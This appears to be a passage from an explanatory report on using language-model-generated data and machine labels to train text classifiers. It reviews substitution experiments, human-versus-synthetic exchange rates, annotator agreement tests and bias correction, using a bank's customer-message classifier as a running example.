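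Training on the solutions that passed raised the model's accuracy on two mathematics competitions by an average of 8.4 points. A filter that only asked whether the solution was correct, also five times, gave 4.9 points. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions left the model worse than before, while filtered ones improved it. Strictness can backfire, however, because with only one solution per question the strict filter sometimes left too little to train on. (Why a model's verdict on its own work can add anything is a matter for the section on training on a model's own output.)

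The checks also take a lot of computation. Each solution needs up to 20 calls to the model, so the solutions to the 53,125 mathematics questions could take almost nine million calls. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) describes a program that saves computation by stopping bad samples early. Using simple rules about arithmetic and format, the program checks the problem before the model starts on a solution, then checks again halfway through and at the end. In one example, the model computed 3 × 60 where it needed 4 × 60, and the program stopped it after 254 tokens instead of 875.

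Early stopping saves more tokens when samples fail more often and when more text is left to write at that point. If a problem takes 100 tokens and its solution 600, and 40% of solutions fail at the halfway check, the program saves 40% of 300 tokens, or 120 of the 700 tokens per attempt. Chowdhury and colleagues report savings of 11% to 77%, although one of their models saved only about 1% on chemistry questions. They used a single baseline for all five models, so some of the difference may come from some models writing less. In a separate test, the rules rejected about 3% of good solutions and missed about 9% of bad ones. Early stopping would save the bank little, since a customer message is only 30 words long.

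### Seeds, source text, filter and generator

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, divides its pipeline into prompts, seed data, generators and filters, and the bank would have to make much the same choices.

The seed examples should include awkward cases, such as "Why have you charged me twice?", because a generator shown only typical complaints will write typical complaints. The program can draw a new handful of seeds for each prompt, as Wang and colleagues did. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the bank should also keep the seed examples in the training set.

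If the bank has an archive of real messages, it may not need invented ones and could have a model label the real ones instead. Generated messages are more useful for what the archive lacks, such as complaints about a new product. The prompt can include the product's terms so that the facts are right.

Filtering should start with simple rules that take little compute. The Tucano developers removed texts containing non-Latin characters, a sign that the generator had switched languages, and texts that overlapped with their benchmarks. The bank should delete any generated message that nearly repeats one in its test set. A model can then check whether each remaining message fits its label under the bank's written rule.

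**Generator.** The choice of generator can matter more than the choice of student. When Meng and colleagues replaced CTRL with GPT-2 as the generator, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.8% to 88.2%, but replacing the student with RoBERTa gave 93.0%. A much smaller GPT-2 wrote text too incoherent to train on. The bank should probably use the strongest generator it can afford, since it pays to generate the data only once but has to run the student on every message.

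Before training on the generated messages, someone at the bank should read a random 200 of them, as Wang and colleagues did. This costs about $17 at 8.3 cents each and is enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 40%.

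## Substitution experiments: replacing human examples with generated ones

By reading 200 generated messages, the bank can find out how many have the wrong label, but not whether a student would learn as much from the correctly labeled ones as from real messages. The generated messages may all be alike, or unlike anything a customer sends. To test this, researchers train one student on human data and another on generated data, and compare the two.

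### Training sets of the same size

In a substitution experiment, researchers train identical copies of one model in the same way but on different data. One copy gets human data, another gets generated data, and sometimes others get mixtures. The researchers then score every copy on the same human test set, because the finished classifier will have to handle text that people write.

A human test set slightly favours human training data. If the same staff labelled the bank's training and test messages, a student trained on their labels will pick up their labelling habits, including their mistakes, and score higher for it. Some researchers therefore add a second test set from a different source.

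The training sets should also contain the same number of examples, because students usually learn more from a bigger set. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZEROGEN*, had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, write 200,000 examples for each of six tasks, without any human examples to guide it. They trained two small students. One was DistilBERT, a shortened BERT with 66 million weights, and the other was an LSTM, an older kind of network, with about 7 million. The table gives percentages of correct answers for five of the tasks:

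| Task | Human examples | DistilBERT, human data | DistilBERT, generated data | LSTM, human data | LSTM, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive or negative) | 6,900 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 2,500 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 58.9 |
| IMDb (longer film reviews) | 25,000 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 105,000 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
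| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87,000 | 76.3 | 25.5 | 41.9 | 12.4 |

Students trained on generated data did better than those trained on human data on RTE, for both the LSTM and DistilBERT, and on SST-2 for the LSTM only. Ye and colleagues think this is because the generated sets were larger, with 29 generated reviews for every human one on SST-2 and 80 generated examples for every human one on RTE. Both students did poorly on RTE with either kind of data, relative to the accuracy of about 50% that guessing gets. Human data gave much better results on tasks where the human set was large.

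This comparison is useful for a bank that can afford 2,500 labels and generate as many messages as it likes, but it doesn't show how good each generated example is.

### Ten tasks with GPT-3.5 as the generator

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, kept the sizes equal. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 texts for each label in ten classification tasks, and the researchers cut the larger of the human and generated sets down to the size of the smaller. They generated everything twice, once from instructions alone and once with a few real examples in each prompt as seeds. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100 for students based on RoBERTa:

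| Task | Human data | Generated, no seeds | Generated, with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two things in a sentence | 97.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| Spam text messages | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Film reviews | 89.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 91.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
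| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 |

On average, human data led by 17.0 points over data generated without seeds and by 7.2 points over data generated with them. (The paper gives 6.7 for the second figure because it misprints the film-review gap as 1.6 points when the scores differ by 6.6.) Seeds helped a lot, but Li and colleagues drew them from a pool containing 10% of each original training set. That can mean hundreds or thousands of human examples, so a bank with 50 labelled messages couldn't replicate this setup.

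Li and colleagues suspected that generated data do worst on subjective tasks, so they asked 54 crowdworkers to compare the tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. A task was objective if its labels depended on clear features of the text, such as keywords, and not on personal interpretation. The workers judged news topics, relations, spam and film reviews the least subjective. Without seeds, the average gap was 5.8 points on these four tasks and 24.4 on the other six. With seeds, the gaps were 3.6 and 9.5 points.

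The same pattern appeared within single tasks. Li and colleagues had at least three crowdworkers label each text in a sample of the test data, and measured agreement as the share of workers who chose the most common label. If four out of five workers call a message a complaint, its agreement is 0.8. On eight of the ten tasks, students trained on unseeded generated data were more accurate on texts with higher agreement. The pattern was usually weaker for students trained on human data, which suggests that it does not arise only because texts that divide people are hard for any classifier.

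One reason may be that the official label of a disputed text depends partly on who happened to vote, which a generator can't reproduce. Another is that many of these tasks have rules that aren't in the prompt. For humour, a few seeds cut the gap from 42 points to 13, presumably by showing GPT-3.5 what sort of text counted. Sarcasm is harder to explain, since seeds narrowed that gap only from 38 points to 30. The headlines in that task came from a few news sources, so a student trained on the real ones may partly have learned to recognise the source, which it couldn't learn from generated headlines.

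On the irony task, by contrast, models trained on seeded generated data scored 9 points higher than models trained on human data. Li and colleagues suggest that writing ironic tweets is a kind of creative writing that models are good at. They didn't test this explanation, and one exception in ten tasks is weak evidence for it.

The bank's two tasks probably fall on different sides of this divide. Sorting banking queries into 77 categories depends mostly on what the customer is asking about. Whether "Why have you charged me twice?" is a complaint is a judgement on which two members of staff might disagree.

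### Objective tasks that still go wrong

Subjectivity is not the whole explanation, because generated data can also fail badly on tasks with clear answers. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared human and generated sets on four tasks, with RoBERTa-large as the student and four open generators of 7 to 12 billion weights:

| Task | Human data | Best of the generated sets |
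|---|---|---|
| Film reviews on a five-point scale | 58.1 | 43.0 |
| Emotions in tweets (several labels allowed) | 59.0 | 40.8 |
| Word classes (noun, verb and so on) | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Grammatical parsing | 93.2 | 24.9 |

Students trained on human data also did better on tests from other sources. For example, a student trained on human film reviews scored 57.1 on Yelp reviews, while the best student trained on generated ones scored 44.1.

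Word classes and parsing are among the most objective language tasks, but examples for them are hard to generate. A generated film review only has to match a label chosen in advance. In parsing, the generator has to link each word to the word it depends on, and the links must form a tree. A small model gets much of this structure wrong, and the researchers had to repair roughly 28% of the links before the trees were valid.

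Generated data can still work well in a specialist subject. *RadAnnotate* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to mark findings in radiology reports, once on real reports and once on the same number of generated ones. The model trained on generated reports typically scored within one or two F1 points of the one trained on real reports. For findings that the radiologist was unsure about, the scores were almost identical (0.7561 and 0.7564). Radiologists express doubt in a few stock phrases, such as "may represent", which a generator can probably learn from a few seed examples.

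### Replacing only part of the human data

A developer who has some human data can combine it with generated data. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed, replaced more and more of it with generated examples, and trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting sets. They used eight datasets, four for checking a claim against a passage and four for answering questions about a passage. GPT-3.5 received the same passages that people had worked from, along with three human examples, and wrote its own claims or questions and answers.

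On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered the score only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. Ashok and May then looked more closely at that last 10%, with 5,000 training examples in most cases. Student models with 125 human examples among the 5,000 did reliably better than those with none.

They repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, with other student models, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. The drop at the end appeared each time, though not always at the same point. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were noisier and the pattern didn't hold in a minority of cases.

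The 125 human examples matter so much partly because the first human examples usually add more than later ones do. They also seem to teach the student the habits of a particular dataset, such as how strictly its annotators judged a claim. When Ashok and May trained the student on several claim-checking datasets and tested it on one it hadn't seen, human data were still better, but the score now fell steadily as the generated share rose, with no sharp drop at the end. In the question-answering tasks, the 125 examples may teach the student to be brief. The generated answers were longer than human ones, and the main score, BLEU, measures how closely an answer's wording matches a human answer.

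This shouldn't be a problem for the bank, because it wants its classifier to learn the habits of its own staff. 125 of its own labelled messages should therefore be worth including, but the result gives it less reason to buy 125 from another bank.

Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found a similar benefit on six classification tasks. They trained RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from GPT-3.5, with and without 100 human examples. Adding the human examples raised the average F1 score from 0.40 to 0.57 on emotions in tweets and from 0.60 to 0.74 on news topics. Most of the generation methods had already used those 100 examples as seeds, so training on them directly helped even when GPT-3.5 had been prompted with them.

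The effect was largest on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. A student trained on data from one way of prompting GPT-3.5 scored only 0.19. With the 100 human examples added, it scored 0.75, close to the 0.77 from 1,000 human examples. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 often put words such as "only" or "significant" into questions whose answer was "no", so a student could learn to look for those words and ignore the passage. This probably explains only part of the low score. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions, the score also rose to 0.77, but the number of questions with such words fell only from 230 to 208.

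They also tested how much generated data help when some human data are already available. With 100 human examples, adding generated ones improved the scores by 3% to 26%. With 1,000, only four of the six tasks improved, and by less than 5%. This agrees with the SuperGen results on sentence pairs, where generated texts helped student models only when they had few human examples.

Other experiments found no sudden drop near the end. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) also held the size fixed and found that the performance of three models on two tasks declined gradually as the generated share grew. In *RadAnnotate*, adding 30% generated data to real reports slightly lowered the scores on three of four types of finding. The researchers suspect that the generated reports contained findings without labels, which would teach the student to overlook them.

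In these results, generated examples are consistently less useful than human ones from the same source. The results differ on how smoothly the loss grows as more human examples are replaced, which probably depends on the task and the generator. A bank with 5,000 good labels has no reason to replace 4,500 of them. If it has 125, it should keep them in the training set and generate the rest.

### How many generated examples one human example is worth

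Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate between the two kinds of data. They trained students on generated sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a₀ + a₁ × ln(number of generated examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a generated set and measured the new score. Solving the equation for the number of examples gives the size of the purely generated set that would do equally well:

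equivalent size = exp((new score − a₀) / a₁)

Suppose a₀ is 50 and a₁ is 3. A student trained on 5,000 generated examples should score 50 + 3 × 8.52, or 75.6. If adding 200 human examples raises the score to 77, the equivalent size is exp(27 / 3) = exp(9), or about 8,100 generated examples. The 200 human examples improve the score as much as 3,100 more generated ones would, so each is equivalent to about 15.

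Small errors in the scores change the estimate a lot. If the new score had been 76, the equivalent size would have been about 5,800, and each human example would have been worth 4 generated ones. If it had been 78, the equivalent size would have been 11,300, and each human example would have been worth 32. Two students trained on the same data can easily differ by a point.

Ashok and May repeated the calculation with generated sets of several sizes. The table shows how many extra generated examples it took to match 200 human ones:

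| Dataset | Mean | Median | Median per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 1,155 | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 17,333 | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 17,671 | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 281,951 | 36,901 | 185 |

The FairyTaleQA figures are so large because the curve for generated data had almost stopped rising. When a₁ is close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number, so the equivalent size becomes very large. Ashok and May read these figures as a sign that human data may allow a level of performance that no quantity of generated data would reach, not as literal equivalents. On FEVER, performance soon levelled off at the same point with both kinds of data, so extra examples of either kind added little.

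On WANLI, one human example is worth about 88 generated ones on average, so human examples are the better buy if each costs less than 88 times as much as a generated one. The paper gives the threshold as 73 and reverses the comparison, as if the generated example had to cost more. If the bank pays 8.3 cents for a human label and 0.7 cents for a generated message, which is what GPT-3's self-written tasks cost, the ratio is 12 and labels are the better buy. If a generated message costs a tenth of a cent, the ratio is 83 and the two are about equally good value.

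A model drafted WANLI's "human" examples and people checked them, so the exchange rate on this dataset measures the value of human selection, correction and labelling, and is weak evidence about the value of human writing.

### Small training sets in eleven languages

In English, the bank can often do without generated data, because a large model can sort its messages from an instruction alone. That is less true in Welsh or Telugu. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) tested three tasks (identifying sentiment, topic, and what a user wants from a virtual assistant) in 11 languages, five of which have little text online. They showed Llama 3 70B ten human examples of each task in each language and had it write 200 new ones per label. They then trained four much smaller models on the generated examples and ran everything 20 times.

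The student models outscored the 70-billion-parameter model that generated their training data, even with as few as 50 generated examples. With the full set, the average gain was 10 points. In the languages with the least text, ordinary fine-tuning gained 13 points and instruction tuning gained 18. In English and German, ordinary fine-tuning gained 5 to 6 points and instruction tuning gained 11.

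The average combines very different results across tasks. On the assistant requests, which had ten categories, students in the low-resource languages beat the generator by up to 40 points. On sentiment in those languages, a fine-tuned student approached the generator's score only after training on all 400 examples, and in English and German it stayed about 5 points behind.

The comparison also slightly favored the students. Pecher and colleagues gave the generator no examples when it classified texts, but they produced the students' training data from prompts with ten human examples. Some of the students' lead may come from those examples, and the generator might have improved as much if its own prompt had included them. The paper still makes a good case for a small student, which is far cheaper to run.

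Pecher and colleagues also trained the students on human labels. Up to about 100 examples, human and generated data gave similar results. Beyond that, students trained on human data kept improving while the others levelled off. With the full training set, students trained on human data scored up to 10 points higher in languages with little or moderate amounts of text, and up to 5 points higher in English and German. Training on generated data also failed more often, sometimes leaving a student worse than guessing, because the student overfitted the generated examples.

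So generated data helped most in the languages where human labels also helped most. A bank in Wales with no labelled Welsh messages should probably generate some, and should also start collecting real ones.

Small training sets may also make generated data look better than they are. On English sarcasm, Pecher and colleagues found human data ahead by at most 4 points, whereas the gap on sarcastic headlines was 30 points even with seeds. The two comparisons differ in dataset and generator, but also in training set size. A few hundred human examples may be too few to teach a student model sarcasm, which would leave human data with little advantage.

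### When the training data are written answers

The comparisons so far mostly involve labels. For answers, such as the bank's replies to customers, generated data can work better than the same amount of human data. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) kept the questions in several datasets and replaced the original answers with ones from a stronger model. Small models trained on the new answers did much better than those trained on the originals. The researchers think this is because the new answers had cleaner formatting and well-written reasoning steps. Generating the questions too didn't always help. In Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the small models did slightly worse with generated questions and answers than with new answers alone.

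Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, worked on something closer to the bank's problem, which was answering customers' questions from the manual for a Samsung television. Llama 3 8B was the student. One training set had 534 questions that people had written, and the other had 416 questions that a model had written from the same parts of the manual. Three annotators judged the students' answers to 100 test questions:

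| Model | Good answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 75 |
| Trained on human questions, answers corrected by hand | 69 |
| Trained on human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 70 |
| Trained on questions and answers from GPT-4o | 78 |
| Trained on questions and answers from Llama 3 8B | 82 |
| The same, plus 100 examples of saying "I don't know" | 91 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 88 |

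Training on the generated questions gave better results than training on the human questions. The experiment did not test human-written answers, because Llama 3 also answered the human questions, and a person or GPT-4o then corrected those answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the human questions were harder to learn from because they were more varied and less familiar to the student.

With 100 test questions, most of these differences could be chance. Only the model trained on the "I don't know" examples was significantly better than Llama 3 without fine-tuning. Lewis and colleagues made those examples by pairing a question with the wrong page of the manual and having Llama 3 explain that it couldn't find the answer. The bank would have to do something similar, because its customers will ask about things its help pages don't cover.

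### The same money instead of the same number

Comparing equal numbers of examples is the right way to judge quality, but a developer usually has a fixed budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and generated preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human judgement of which of two replies is better costs $1.30. For the generated data, a model with 8 billion weights wrote a conversation and two possible replies, and a larger model judged each pair 32 times. This cost about one cent per example for helpful replies and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of that was for judging, which cost $1,053 for the set of helpful replies, compared with $16 for writing the text.

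They trained three student models with 7 to 8 billion weights, first to imitate the preferred replies and then to favour them over the rejected ones. A separate judge model compared each student's reply with a reference reply. A student's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

With $400, a developer could buy 307 human judgements or about 39,000 generated ones. Student models trained on the generated data made most of their gains within that budget, and more data added little and sometimes did harm. The win rate of one model, Olmo 3, fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data barely changed the student models' results at these budgets. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human judgements, human data overtook the best generated result on helpful replies for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

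That 10,000 is close to the number of generated examples that $100 would buy for helpful replies. For two of the models, human judgements therefore seem to have been better per example, but not by enough to make up for costing roughly 130 times as much.

A small amount of human data can also be worse than none. Before training on human examples, Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of 0.41 on summaries. Training on 230 examples lowered it to 0.20, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small set damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve on it.

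Mixing human and generated data didn't help here either, even though 125 human examples had helped a lot in Ashok and May's experiments. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human judgements. With Llama 3.1 on summaries, the mixtures scored 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for generated data alone. The scoring methods may explain the contrast. Ashok and May scored students on how well they matched human labels and answers, so learning human habits helped. Banerjee and colleagues used a model as the judge, and its scores may not reward those habits. The judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

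Human data also vary in quality. Training on one source, a collection of Reddit comments in which the higher-scored comment is the preferred one, made all three models worse. Jokes and early comments also get votes on Reddit, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. The best human source for helpfulness, HelpSteer3, used annotators with written guidelines, which the bank should have as well.

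### Old generators and leaked datasets

Most of these generators are weak by current standards. GPT-3.5 wrote the data in the studies by Ashok and May and by Li, Zhu and colleagues. Even the 2026 studies by Lago and colleagues, Pecher and colleagues, and Banerjee and colleagues used open models with 70 billion weights or fewer. Banerjee and colleagues say that a stronger generator might raise the ceiling they found.

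The choice of generator affects how well the student model performs. *MisSynth* (2025) trained the same student, Phi-4, to recognise fallacies in arguments that misuse scientific studies, using training data from four OpenAI models. The student scored 0.705 with data from GPT-5, 0.690 with o4-mini, 0.653 with GPT-4.1 and 0.621 with o3. This order doesn't simply follow general ability, because o3 is a stronger model than o4-mini. Li, Bonatti and colleagues also found that a generator's own score on a task didn't predict how well its students would do. GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 on film reviews, where its students scored 0.85, and 0.30 on emotions in tweets, where its students scored 0.40.

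A stronger generator would probably close much of the gap in tasks like parsing, where the labels were wrong. It would help less where the generator lacks information, such as the bank's rule for what counts as a complaint.

Leaked datasets could bias the comparison the other way. A generator whose pre-training data included a public dataset could write examples unusually close to the test questions, making its data look better than they would on a private task. Ashok and May compared datasets published before GPT-3.5's training cut-off with two published after it, WANLI and FACTIFY, and found no clear difference in the pattern. Lago and colleagues deleted generated texts that nearly repeated human ones. Neither check rules out leakage entirely, and if it occurred, human data's true lead is probably larger than the published one.

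The bank's messages are private, so its own experiment wouldn't have this problem. If it has 400 labelled messages, it can train one student on those, one on 4,000 generated messages, and one on both, and score all three on its 500 test messages. If the student trained on both is no better than the one trained on the 400 labelled messages, the bank can stop generating messages and spend the money on labels.

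## Annotation studies: machine labels on texts that people wrote

The bank can buy fewer labels from people by having a language model label the 20,000 old messages in its archive, for about a tenth of a cent each. The messages are real, so only the labels can be wrong. How much those errors matter depends on whether the bank wants to count complaints or train a student model.

### Agreement between annotators

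An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels. Most annotation tasks have no answer key, so researchers ask several people to label the same texts and check how often they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of texts that two annotators label the same way, but it overstates their agreement when one label is rare. Suppose two members of staff each mark 10 of 100 messages as complaints, and only five of those messages are the same. They agree on 90% of the messages, but each marked only half of the other's complaints.

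Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing the disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two staff members disagree on 10% of messages. If each had assigned the same number of complaint labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

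Researchers often reduce several people's labels to one by majority vote and then score a model on how often it matches the majority, but the majority can be wrong. Suppose three people sort messages into complaints and questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a model that never made a mistake would score only about 90%. A fourth person who was also right 80% of the time would score about 74%. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Real mistakes are not independent. Some texts are harder than others and some annotators are consistently less reliable, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), so asking more people removes less of the error than this calculation suggests.

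### ChatGPT against crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), the best-known early study, appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation. The researchers trained political science students to supply the reference labels. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got the same written instructions as the students. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant and whether it supported a particular US internet law.

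On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, and two students 79%. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at its normal temperature and 97% at a lower one.

These figures make ChatGPT look somewhat better than it was. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed on the label, which leaves out the hardest cases. A model that gives a text the same label each time may also be repeating a mistake. On a fresh set of tweets from 2023, ChatGPT was only 59% accurate at deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation.

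Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, had ChatGPT sort website texts into news and other material. Small changes to the prompt's wording could change the labels, as could repeating the same prompt. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from published social science. They found promising results that depended heavily on the dataset and the task, so they advised checking the model against human labels for every new task.

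The finding about crowd workers has held up. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts. Another 165 crowd workers labelled some of the texts, and they agreed with the students less than the recent models did.

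All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. On the seven questions where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly about the texts that divided the students.

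Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from unclear texts and unclear rules. For one question, Nakamura and colleagues wrote more explicit instructions, with guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several of the models came close to that. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. The comparison favors the models in one respect, because the students had no training or practice on the tasks and a well-trained team would have agreed more. The bank can easily apply this lesson, and should settle in writing whether "Why have you charged me twice?" is a complaint before any person or model labels anything.

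### A test for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people.

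Suppose Asha, Ben, Carol and a language model each sort the same 100 messages into complaints and questions. The model's labels are closer than Asha's to Ben's and Carol's on 14 messages, Asha's are closer on 12, and the other 74 are ties. Ties count for both sides, so the model does at least as well as Asha on 88% of messages, and she does at least as well as the model on 86%. The test then subtracts 15 points from Asha's figure because her labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 15 points for skilled annotators, 10 for crowd workers and 20 for experts. The model beats Asha if its lead over her reduced figure is too large to be explained by chance.

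| Left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | Model's figure | Person's figure | After the 15-point reduction | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 14 | 12 | 74 | 88% | 86% | 71% | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 80 | 88% | 92% | 77% | Yes |
| Carol | 1 | 12 | 87 | 88% | 99% | 84% | No, the lead could be chance |

The model's figure is the same in every row because it loses only on the 12 messages where all three people agreed and it didn't. To pass the test, it has to win against at least half of the people, and it wins against two of the three. Carol's labels would still be better than the model's if she had time to label 20,000 messages.

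Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a dataset of skin lesion photographs, where the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape.

The test requires the same people to label every text, which crowd workers seldom do. Omar and colleagues replaced it in November 2026 with a version that drops this requirement. They draw three human labels for each text, swap one for the model's label, and calculate alpha before and after. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%, with an allowance for chance. For example, if the three people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

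One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset with one standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed strongly there (an alpha of 0.90), and the best mixed group reached only 0.61.

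These results are less encouraging than those from the political science texts, probably because 11 of the 18 models were small open ones and because some of the datasets had much more consistent human labels to match. The test itself seems sound. On a dataset of small photographs with known right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. Passing means little if people barely agree, because a model that labels at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

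### When label errors change a conclusion

A model can pass such a test and still mislead an analyst who uses its labels to compare groups. Suppose 20% of messages to a bank are complaints, both in its app and by email, but app messages are blunter and the model mistakes some blunt questions for complaints. It labels 24% of app messages and 20% of emails as complaints. Its app labels are about 96% accurate, but its mistakes create a difference between the channels that doesn't exist. With 5,000 messages from each channel, the gap is nearly five times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would treat it as almost certainly real. Labelling more messages with the model would shrink the standard error without removing the bias.

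Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and counted the machine-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

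The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, compared with 53% for random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. With GPT-4o's labels, an effect appeared in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, it disappeared in 32% of cases and pointed the wrong way in another 4%.

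Some of these wrong conclusions are borderline cases, such as a difference that is just significant with human labels and just short of significance with machine labels. Errors were most common around that threshold, though they also occurred well away from it. The models are also old by now, and newer ones would probably do better. Size alone didn't help much, as going from 8 to 70 billion weights in the Llama family lowered the risk only from 37% to 32%.

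Anyone who wants a particular result can also try different models and prompts until one produces it. In 94% of the cases where human labels showed no effect, Baumann and colleagues could find a combination of model and prompt that produced a significant one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing a particular set of errors. The bank's analysts should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see any results, and record every combination they try.

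### Correcting 10,000 machine labels with 200 human ones

An analyst can remove this bias from an average without finding the individual mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of texts with both human and machine labels to measure how far the machine labels lean, and subtract the lean from the result on the large set:

estimate = average machine label in the large set − average of (machine label − human label) in the small set

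Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its messages are complaints, and counts each complaint as 1 and everything else as 0. The model labels 10,000 messages and marks 3,000 as complaints, or 30%. The bank then picks another 200 messages at random, and both its staff and the model label them. The model marks 18 of them as complaints when the staff don't, and misses 6 that the staff mark as complaints. The average difference between the model's labels and the staff's is (18 − 6) / 200, or 0.06, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6%, or 24%.

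The margin of error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the machine labels / 10,000)

The variance of the differences is 24/200 − 0.06², or 0.1164, and the variance of the machine labels is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Together they give a margin of 4.8 points. The table compares this margin with the alternatives, assuming that staff found 48 complaints among the 200.

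| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 200 human labels only | 24% | 18.1% to 29.9% |
| Both, corrected | 24% | 19.2% to 28.8% |

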